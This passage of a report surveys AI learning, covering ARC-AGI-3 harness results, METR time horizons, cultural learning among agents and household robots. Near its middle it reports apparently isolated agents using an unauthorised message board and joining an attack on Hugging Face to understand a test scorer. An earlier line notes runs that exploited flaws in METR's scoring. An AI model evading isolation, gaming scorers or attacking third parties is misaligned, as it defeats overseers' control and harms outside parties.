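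Here ∇*L* is the direction in which changing the weights increases that error fastest. When the directions for the two skills broadly agree, the product in brackets is positive and practising the new skill also improves the old one, but when they conflict, the product is negative and the old skill gets worse. If the new training data contain no examples of the old skill, nothing corrects the damage, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

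Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, but this requires keeping the old data and using more computing power. The AI researcher Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, interviewed in *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, compares such stores of past experience with the brain's memory for particular events. Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on for each job, but the add-ons accumulate, and choosing the right one remains a problem.

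Forgetting doesn't matter when tasks are independent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the foundation's 2024 contest on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles that take people about 30 seconds each. The breakthrough technique was to train the model further during the test, and it reached 53.5% on the private puzzles. A system can discard the changes from this training after each puzzle, but an employee has to keep old skills while learning new ones.

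### A test made of unfamiliar games

The foundation's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests whether a system can learn by acting. It consists of small puzzle games that the foundation designed to differ from existing video games and from each other. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

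The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

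The score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², where *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is the number taken by a typical tester among those who finished the level. If *h* is 10, a system that takes 10 actions gets full marks, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. The foundation stops a run at about five times *h* to save money. A system can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by taking fewer than *h* actions, but the total for a game cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the last contributes a third of the score and the first a fifteenth.

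In Chollet's terms, the actions measure experience (*E*). *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score ignores reasoning time and computing power. The score also doesn't adjust for prior knowledge (*P*). Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test of this kind should not compare people with systems that have more prior knowledge, and language models have trained on far more text than anyone could read. The foundation relies on the games being new, but practice on similar puzzles can still help. It found that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number code for the colours in earlier ARC puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned the code.

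When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% after rescoring in April. A system could earn about that much by matching people on the first level of one in every thirteen games and completing no other levels. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The previous record was 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

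### What memory adds

In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts the history when it grows long. The table compares the two harnesses at each reasoning setting.

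| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model is the same in both columns, so the gap comes from how much of its own work it retains. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. For these games, keeping earlier reasoning helped more than doing more reasoning on each move. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it also used about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with the adapter.

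OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest history beyond 175,000 characters. That leaves room for about 42 grids of 4,096 cells, fewer than the roughly 50 actions some levels take. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its settings work best, but the foundation's September tests support its explanation.

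A harness can also raise scores without providing much evidence of learning. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on games the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. That harness evidently contained a strategy that suited only some games. Preserving reasoning and summarising history, by contrast, are general features that OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products.

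The Standard harness is better for comparing models. According to The Decoder, the foundation responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, and TNW admits that its early coverage wrongly compared 7.8% with 99.9%. The adapter score is more relevant to what a system could learn at work, because workers remember their earlier thinking from one action to the next.

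Other companies have since caught up. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%, including GPT-6.2 at 100%. Many smaller models are still far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can be good at solving fixed puzzles and still be poor at learning by exploring.

### From games to jobs

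Astra learned the games without any change to its weights. It kept notes in a shorthand it invented as it played, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added rules for combat and later for moving guards. It also wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

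Astra at maximum effort in the adapter used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

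These results weaken the foundation's claim, made a few months earlier in *ARC-AGI-3*, that current reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. The games require very little knowledge of any field, so Astra's success counts against the first condition. It does not test the second, because the games give clear feedback by ending a level when the player wins.

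Most jobs give less clear feedback. A bookkeeper may not learn for months that she recorded an expense wrongly, and she has to find out what her manager wants as well as how the accounts work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, but the model has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, where working out the goal is part of the test. Unlike the hidden goal of a game, which is fixed, the goals of a job depend on other people and can change. Oudeyer similarly argues that people never finish learning the rules of social interaction, because culture keeps changing them.

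Jobs also last much longer than these games, each of which the foundation designed for a session of about 20 minutes. Astra's success is strong evidence that a model can learn a small, unfamiliar system quickly, but it doesn't show that the model would keep improving over a year in one workplace.

### Whether memory tools are enough

The results from ARC-AGI-3 support the view that existing models need only better memory. Two general features tripled one model's score and raised another's to nearly 100%. Some outside developers have gone further. Tycho, a harness listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, lets a model have a working simulation of the game built and tested before relying on it to plan. Its developers report a score of 100% on the public games, but these are easier than the private ones, and ARC Prize does not normally verify such scores.

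Others think a different kind of system is necessary. Goldfeder and colleagues favour systems that learn to predict how the world behaves, and Byrnes expects AGI to come from an algorithm unlike today's language models. The best argument for this view is that notes can hold only what someone can write down. A person can read a good description of how to drive and still drive badly until practice makes the skill fast and automatic. A model with fixed weights has to rebuild its understanding from notes each time, and the more it learns about a job, the more notes it has to search and read.

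Developers might avoid this problem by combining notes with regular training. A system could use notes from day to day, and every few months its developers could train it on records of its work, mixed with older examples to prevent forgetting. Whether this counts as learning without being redesigned depends on how much engineering each job requires. If one automatic procedure can train a system to do the work of bookkeepers, paralegals and buyers, adding another job costs little. But *ARC-AGI-3* notes that collecting knowledge of a field and building ways to check answers is expensive. If developers have to do that for every occupation, they are still engineering a specialist system each time.

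Memory tools will probably be enough for many office jobs, where newcomers mostly lack facts and procedures that can be written down. They are less likely to be enough for work that depends on long practice or on judgements that experts can't explain. A useful experiment would be to give an AI system with fixed weights and good notes the same job as a new employee for six months, and check whether it was still improving at the end.

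## Long projects and knowledge that builds up across many agents

An employee who keeps improving for six months is usually also working on projects that last that long. Human achievements depend on such projects and on people building on what others have learned. Researchers have measured how long a task AI systems can complete, but mostly in software. They know much less about whether AI systems can build on one another's findings.

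### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A METR team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

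METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so doubling a task's length counts as the same step whether the task takes an hour or a day. The curve has the form

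*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and a model usually finishes them several times faster. The model's roughly even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier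 ones.

### The trend up to 16 hours

In January 2026 METR (2026) published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again.

| Model | Horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on new tasks (minutes) | Margin of error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
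| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

In the January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 onwards, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by less than four in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. The 89-day estimate is the least certain of the three. The old tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from METR's choice of tasks.

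In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The curve needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails to locate the 50% point, and the strongest models now fail few of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those, and the other times are estimates.

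Two later re-analyses disagree about how far to trust the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3.

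Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In his analysis of 26 AI systems, two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The fast trend behind the 89-day figure starts in this easier range, since METR's horizon for GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was about six minutes. Later doublings in that trend therefore represent more progress than early ones.

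METR published a larger evaluation on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR also reports that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are far longer and more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

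### How much reliability costs

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Setting *P* to 0.8 in the formula gives the horizon at 80% success, *h* / 4^(1/*b*). The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 on the old tasks as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is less than a fifth of the 50% one, which implies that *b* is about 0.8. If the same curve held at 99% success, the horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

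Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview at four hours, which is also a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. METR finds that both horizons grow at similar rates. With a gap like GPT-5's and a doubling every 89 days, the best models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about seven months after reaching 50%. Lower reliability would then delay the use of AI for tasks of that length but not prevent it.

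### From two days to several months

A time horizon of 16 hours is two working days. A working month is about 160 hours, so the horizon would have to grow tenfold to reach a month. That would take about 10 months if the horizon doubled every 89 days, or about 21 months if it doubled every 196 days. These estimates hold only if a month of ordinary work resembles a longer version of METR's tasks.

METR gives several reasons to doubt this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Models did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, and found similar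 exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Companies have begun to publish data on how AI performs in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents, AI systems that act through software tools, completed its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled.

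Naam looks at 80% success instead and finds much slower growth. After adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he calculates a horizon of about nine minutes on real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that forecasts based on METR's chart are at least 33 times higher, and concludes that the chart badly misleads people about real work.

Part of this gap arises because the sources measure time differently. METR's professionals are new to each task, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Naam accepts that someone who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. At ten times, OpenAI's 16 minutes would be 2 hours 40 minutes of a newcomer's time, which is not far below METR's four hours for Mythos Preview. The models in use by October were newer, though, so they should have done better than that. Naam is right that benchmark horizons overstate what AI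 systems can reliably do inside a company, but his largest ratios compare company data with extrapolated horizons that METR has not measured.

None of these figures is for a single AI system running a project for months, but few people do that alone either. An aircraft takes years to design, and the work is divided into much shorter tasks that many people complete, check and document for whoever continues. AI systems with horizons of a day or two could in principle complete equally large projects this way, if each can use what earlier ones left behind.

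### Copying without loss

People build up knowledge over generations by trying different things, copying what works and combining techniques from different places. Machines have a great advantage at copying, because a developer can duplicate a model's weights or a file of notes perfectly, any number of times. In Henrich's model, perfect copying makes the copying loss *α* zero, so even a tiny population would never lose a skill.

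However, a copy of the weights contains only what the model learned in training. What an agent learns on the job is in its context or notes, which another agent has to read and interpret. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed short texts along chains of language models, each of which rewrote or continued the text it received. Although the files were copied exactly, the content changed each time a model restated it. Features such as length and tone drifted towards values typical of the model, and drifted more when the instructions left more freedom.

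Exact copying also preserves mistakes. In the mushroom simulation by Taylor-Davies, some learners copied another forager's choice, while others revised their own beliefs based on what the forager seemed to believe. Copying a bad choice hurt a learner only once, but adopting a false belief affected later decisions too. In simple environments, learners who noticed few features and took beliefs from others died sooner than those who ignored everyone. A false entry in a shared file could similarly affect the later decisions of every agent that reads it.

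Knowledge also depends on other knowledge. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes culture as a web in which some techniques require others, as carts require wheels and axles. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because the navigators expected metric units and the manufacturer had used American ones, a mismatch that copying the numbers more accurately would not have fixed. Similarly, a procedure that one agent wrote for one set of tools may fail for an agent with different tools. Jansson adds that writing and institutions preserve old choices along with useful knowledge. People still type on QWERTY keyboards, although inventors have proposed more efficient layouts. A population of agents that all started from the same perfectly preserved methods might find them just as hard to change.

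### Variation and selection

A population of perfect copies improves only if some of its members do something different. Agents that run on the same weights have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose eleven agents each answer a question correctly 80% of the time, and the group goes with the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

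The best way to choose whom to copy depends on how capable the population is. Taylor-Davies found that evolution favoured copying the most successful individual when members of a population noticed few features, and copying the majority when they noticed more. Capable AI systems might therefore do well to follow the majority, but only if their mistakes differ. Developers can create variety by mixing models from different companies or by giving agents different information and methods, though this may have less effect than they hope. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, review experiments in which large groups, isolated from one another, invented categories for unfamiliar things. The groups arrived at surprisingly similar systems even though their members thought differently.

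Choosing which ideas to keep is probably the harder problem. In code or mathematics, a program can often check whether a new method works, so agents can discard failures with little effort, but in other fields someone has to judge. METR's November evaluation tested this judgment in two ways. Models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also scored philosophical arguments, less well than people did. If a group of agents can't tell its better ideas from its worse ones, it will store both, so its records will grow faster than its knowledge.

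### Small societies of agents

Researchers have watched groups of language-model agents for signs of culture. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues put 25 agents in a simulated town for two days of game time. Each agent kept a written record of its experiences and retrieved the relevant parts before acting. The researchers gave one agent the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 agents knew about it, and five of the 12 invited agents came. The agents accumulated news and acquaintances but no techniques. Larger memories also led to some worse decisions, as agents that had learned about more places began to choose odd ones, such as a bar for lunch.

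In a later experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) added selection. Groups of 12 agents played a game in which one agent could give resources to another, which received twice the amount given. After each generation, the six richest agents stayed, and six new agents read the strategies of those six before writing their own. Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and better off. Groups running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash did not develop the same cooperation, and even the Claude groups varied from run to run.

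Later agents did better because of what earlier ones had written, which is a small case of cumulative culture. But the experimenters did the selecting, by counting resources and removing the agents that did worst. All these models are old by the standards of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models would do.

The largest example so far was an accident. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposedly isolated, had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test in July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked. Evidently, hundreds of agents can share information and act on it together without anyone designing a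 way to do so. But any knowledge they built up served a goal that their developers had not chosen, and three days is too short to tell whether such a group would keep improving its methods or get stuck with its first ones.

### Transmission and invention

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a culture of machines. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to writing, print and libraries, which changed history by giving people access to what others knew but do not make discoveries themselves. On this view, language models transmit and reorganise human knowledge, and new knowledge still has to come from people who test ideas against the world.

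Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is the object most closely associated with drawing, but a teapot works better because its base is round. Children and adults were better than most of the models at choosing tools like the teapot. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games that it had no description of, so the experiment is no longer good evidence that language models can only repeat what they have read.

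Guilbeault and colleagues keep the idea of a cultural technology but consider it incomplete. James Evans, one of the three, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. They describe a language model as both a mirror of culture, which researchers can use to study it, and an engine that changes it. The more people rely on these models to write, advise and decide, the more the models alter the culture they describe, which makes that culture's future harder to predict. Jansson likewise regards language models as products of culture that now filter and recombine information on their own.

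Jansson's account also weakens the contrast between transmitting and inventing, since it describes human creativity as filtering and recombining what people have already learned. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research that uses the existing literature to predict which discoveries separate scientists will make at nearly the same time. If a discovery is that close to existing knowledge, an AI system that has learned the field may be close to making it too. But predicting that someone will make a discovery is easier than making it, and a new combination of ideas adds to knowledge only once someone has found out whether it works.

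For now, people do much of that checking and decide what to keep. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses its own models to build new ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found progress there had roughly doubled in speed, largely because researchers used the models as assistants. Human researchers remained in control, though METR saw signs that the models' fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

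## Physical work in any environment

Most of the tests described so far run on computers, but people settled the continents through physical work. Families who moved into Siberia had to build shelters, find fuel, carry their belongings and mend tools with the stone, bone and hide they found nearby. To do the same, a machine would have to perceive its surroundings, move through them, handle objects, keep working for months and recover from its mistakes.

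Machines are much better at some of these things than others. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed robots task by task for the research group Epoch AI. They left out machines that follow a fixed script or are controlled by a remote operator, which include most robots now in factories. Movement was the most advanced ability. Robots already delivered food in several cities, carried goods around warehouses and inspected infrastructure in remote places.

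Robots are good at perceiving what is in front of their cameras, but many have trouble remembering what is out of view. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk of the robot company Sunday gives the example of a robot clearing a table, which has to remember where the dishwasher is when it is no longer on camera. His team gives its robot a 3D map of the home to help with this.

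Robots that handle objects succeed commercially mainly in workplaces designed around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and a person steps in when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time. Most robots take three to ten times as long as a person, though working 20 hours a day can make up some of the difference.

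Assembly is much harder. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, and the best furniture-building robot only positioned one type of plank while a person put in every screw. Building a shelter from local materials would be harder still, because it takes similar tools and planning but without standard parts or instructions.

### How a robot model learns to move

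Much of the recent progress comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe one from the company Physical Intelligence in *π0.7*. They started with a Google model that had already learned to relate pictures to words and attached a smaller network that produces movements.

They train the model mostly on recordings of robots at work. For each moment in a recording, it receives what the cameras and joint sensors registered, together with a prompt such as "peel vegetables", and has to predict the movements that followed. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the average of

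log *π*(*a* | *o*, *C*).

Here *o* is the recent images and joint positions, *C* is the prompt, *a* is the next stretch of movement, and *π* is the probability the model assigns to that movement. On most of the company's robots, each stretch lasts one second. The robot carries out the first 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, then the model predicts again from new images. If a sleeve slips out of the gripper, the model can adjust its next prediction.

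Developers of language models could start with the text on the internet, but robot developers had no comparable collection of movements. They usually gather one through teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while it records images and movements. Physical Intelligence adds data from other laboratories' robots, videos that people filmed from their own viewpoint, web images and text, and its own robots' earlier attempts, including failures. To keep the model from imitating the failures, annotators mark the mistakes and score each attempt from 1 to 5. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies a score of 5 and no mistakes. Without these labels, adding lower-quality recordings could make the model worse.

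Figure, which makes humanoid robots, collects video through a phone app. *Introducing Index* reports 264,000 downloads across 108 countries and 30 minutes of new video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. Every 1,000 hours includes 373 different tasks in 116 environments. Video is easier to collect than teleoperated recordings, but it doesn't show how hard a hand presses. The company uses simulation for whole-body movement. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a control layer trained entirely in more than 200,000 simulated environments, with varied conditions so that its skills would carry over to real robots.

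π0.7 can also learn some new jobs from instructions alone. A person talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. The researchers then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did the job without a coach about as well as before. The company had never recorded a robot doing this task, although similar appliances appeared in its videos of people and in outside datasets. If coaching works for many jobs, it could greatly reduce the cost of teaching a general robot each new one.

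### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Developers test a model in new places by keeping some homes out of its training data, then stopping changes to the model and counting how often it completes a task in those homes. The strongest results come from the companies that built the robots.

In April 2025, *π0.5* reported that a Physical Intelligence model could put away dishes and laundry in three unfamiliar homes. A year later, Ai and colleagues tested the company's newer model, π0.7, in four unfamiliar kitchens and two bedrooms, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions. Across all their experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on robots that had never done the task. They acknowledge that with so much training data, they can't always tell whether a task is new.

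Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports a higher success rate on a single task. The company's robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in unfamiliar homes, taking a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds each. The clothes ranged from XXS to 8XL and started in piles or baskets, but the test excluded socks and underwear. Sunday set the scoring rules in advance and published the videos, though it graded the results itself.

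Sunday also measured how much varied training data helps. A model trained to fold in only a few settings succeeded 96% of the time in those settings and 14% of the time in new ones. When the company trained the model on its full collection of recordings of people before training it to fold, the model succeeded in all 50 tests in the familiar settings and all 50 in new ones.

In September 2026, Figure tested a wider range of work by having its robot make beds, fold towels and tidy living rooms in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), compared with 9% for a similar model that had not first trained on the videos of people. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* adds that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, and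 the robot had practised these tasks elsewhere. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the results have not had independent peer review.

Tests that compare several developers' models usually give lower success rates, partly because they use older models. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested models on four tasks, including unzipping a bag and folding shorts. The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0, succeeded about 72% of the time in the standard setting, and its success rate was about 14 percentage points lower with unfamiliar objects. Another model, ACT, fell from 48% to 5%. Two other models succeeded only about 13% of the time in the standard setting.

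*RoboArena* (2025) has evaluators at many sites compare two models at a time on real robots. This covers more places than one laboratory could, but it depends on volunteers. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often failed to complete their assigned evaluations.

| Test | Work and setting | Success rate | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* | Four household tasks with unfamiliar objects, using π0 | About 58% | Researchers comparing several models |
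| Ai and colleagues | Folding shirts with a robot that had no laundry training | 80% | Developer |
| Sunday | Folding clothes in unfamiliar homes | 99.1% of 785 trials | Developer |
| 爱范儿 | Beds, towels and tidying in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% of 420 trials | Developer (Figure) |

Robots do much worse on broader benchmarks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. On a deliberately difficult set of simulated household tasks, the research institute Ai2 reports success rates of 20.6% for its own model and 10.3% for π0.5. Stanford's figure predates the Sunday and Figure tests, but those tests don't refute it, since each covers only a few chores. They are good evidence that robots can carry a practised skill into a new home, but much weaker evidence that robots can do whatever a new home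 requires.

### The teleoperation argument

A cheap robot can do laundry, make coffee and do other chores when a person steers it, but not on its own. Its motors, grippers and cameras are the same in both cases, so the main limit must be control. If this teleoperation argument is right, better software could quickly turn existing machines into useful workers.

Ai and colleagues made an unusually direct comparison between a model, π0.7, and human operators. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours' experience, folded shirts by remote control using a pair of large industrial arms. They had never folded shirts with these arms, and π0.7 had no laundry data from them. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%, so on this task the model controlled the arms nearly as well as people did. But people using their own hands would almost never fail to fold a shirt, so at least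 some of the operators' failures must have come from the arms, the remote controls or lack of practice with them.

Touch is the most obvious difference between a person's hands and a robot's. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who devised a set of household challenges says he expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, after people demonstrated the tasks many times. Rivière and Denain note that the robot was about five times slower than a person at turning the key, and that the company's robots had an average success rate of around 52% across these challenges.

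*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* defends the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that robots need touch. Many robot models have very short memories, so each image must contain everything relevant to the next movement. As a gripper closes, its fingers can hide the object from the camera, and touch could then provide the missing information. Figure has added fingertip sensors and palm cameras to its newest robot. Touch still seems unnecessary for many chores, but it could make robots faster and more reliable.

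Better fingers would help too. π0.7's robots have grippers with two parallel jaws, which are enough to fold a shirt. Many tools, such as scissors, are designed for a hand with a thumb and several fingers that move separately. A skilled operator can sometimes get a gripper to use them anyway, but folding laundry doesn't show that the same gripper could stitch a tent or splice a rope.

Teleoperation demonstrations are also weak evidence of endurance, because most last only minutes. A humanoid robot typically runs for a few hours on a charge. A kilogram of body fat stores about 9 kilowatt-hours, while a kilogram of lithium battery stores about 0.25. Motors waste much less energy than muscles, but fat still provides roughly ten times as much useful work per kilogram. This hardly matters in a house with electric sockets, but a robot that travels for days in the cold would have to carry a generator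 or return to one.

Factories provide the best evidence on durability. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's earlier robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts, or about one every 50 seconds. It ran for about 1,250 hours, less than a full-time employee would work in ten months. Sacra's *Figure AI* reports that the company redesigned the forearm and wrist electronics because of what it learned in the pilot, and now has 40 newer robots at the plant.

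The teleoperation argument is convincing for housework, where power and repairs are close by. In remote places, drained batteries or worn parts could stop even a robot with perfect control. Control includes deciding what to do as well as how to move. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors of robot models. Adding a supervisor made the robot model somewhat worse at tasks it could already do, though the best supervisors recovered most of the loss. The strongest language models helped with tasks the robot model could not do alone.

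### Reliability over many steps

Long jobs demand much greater reliability than short ones. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is

*P* = *p*^*n*.

A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps therefore completes 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
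| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

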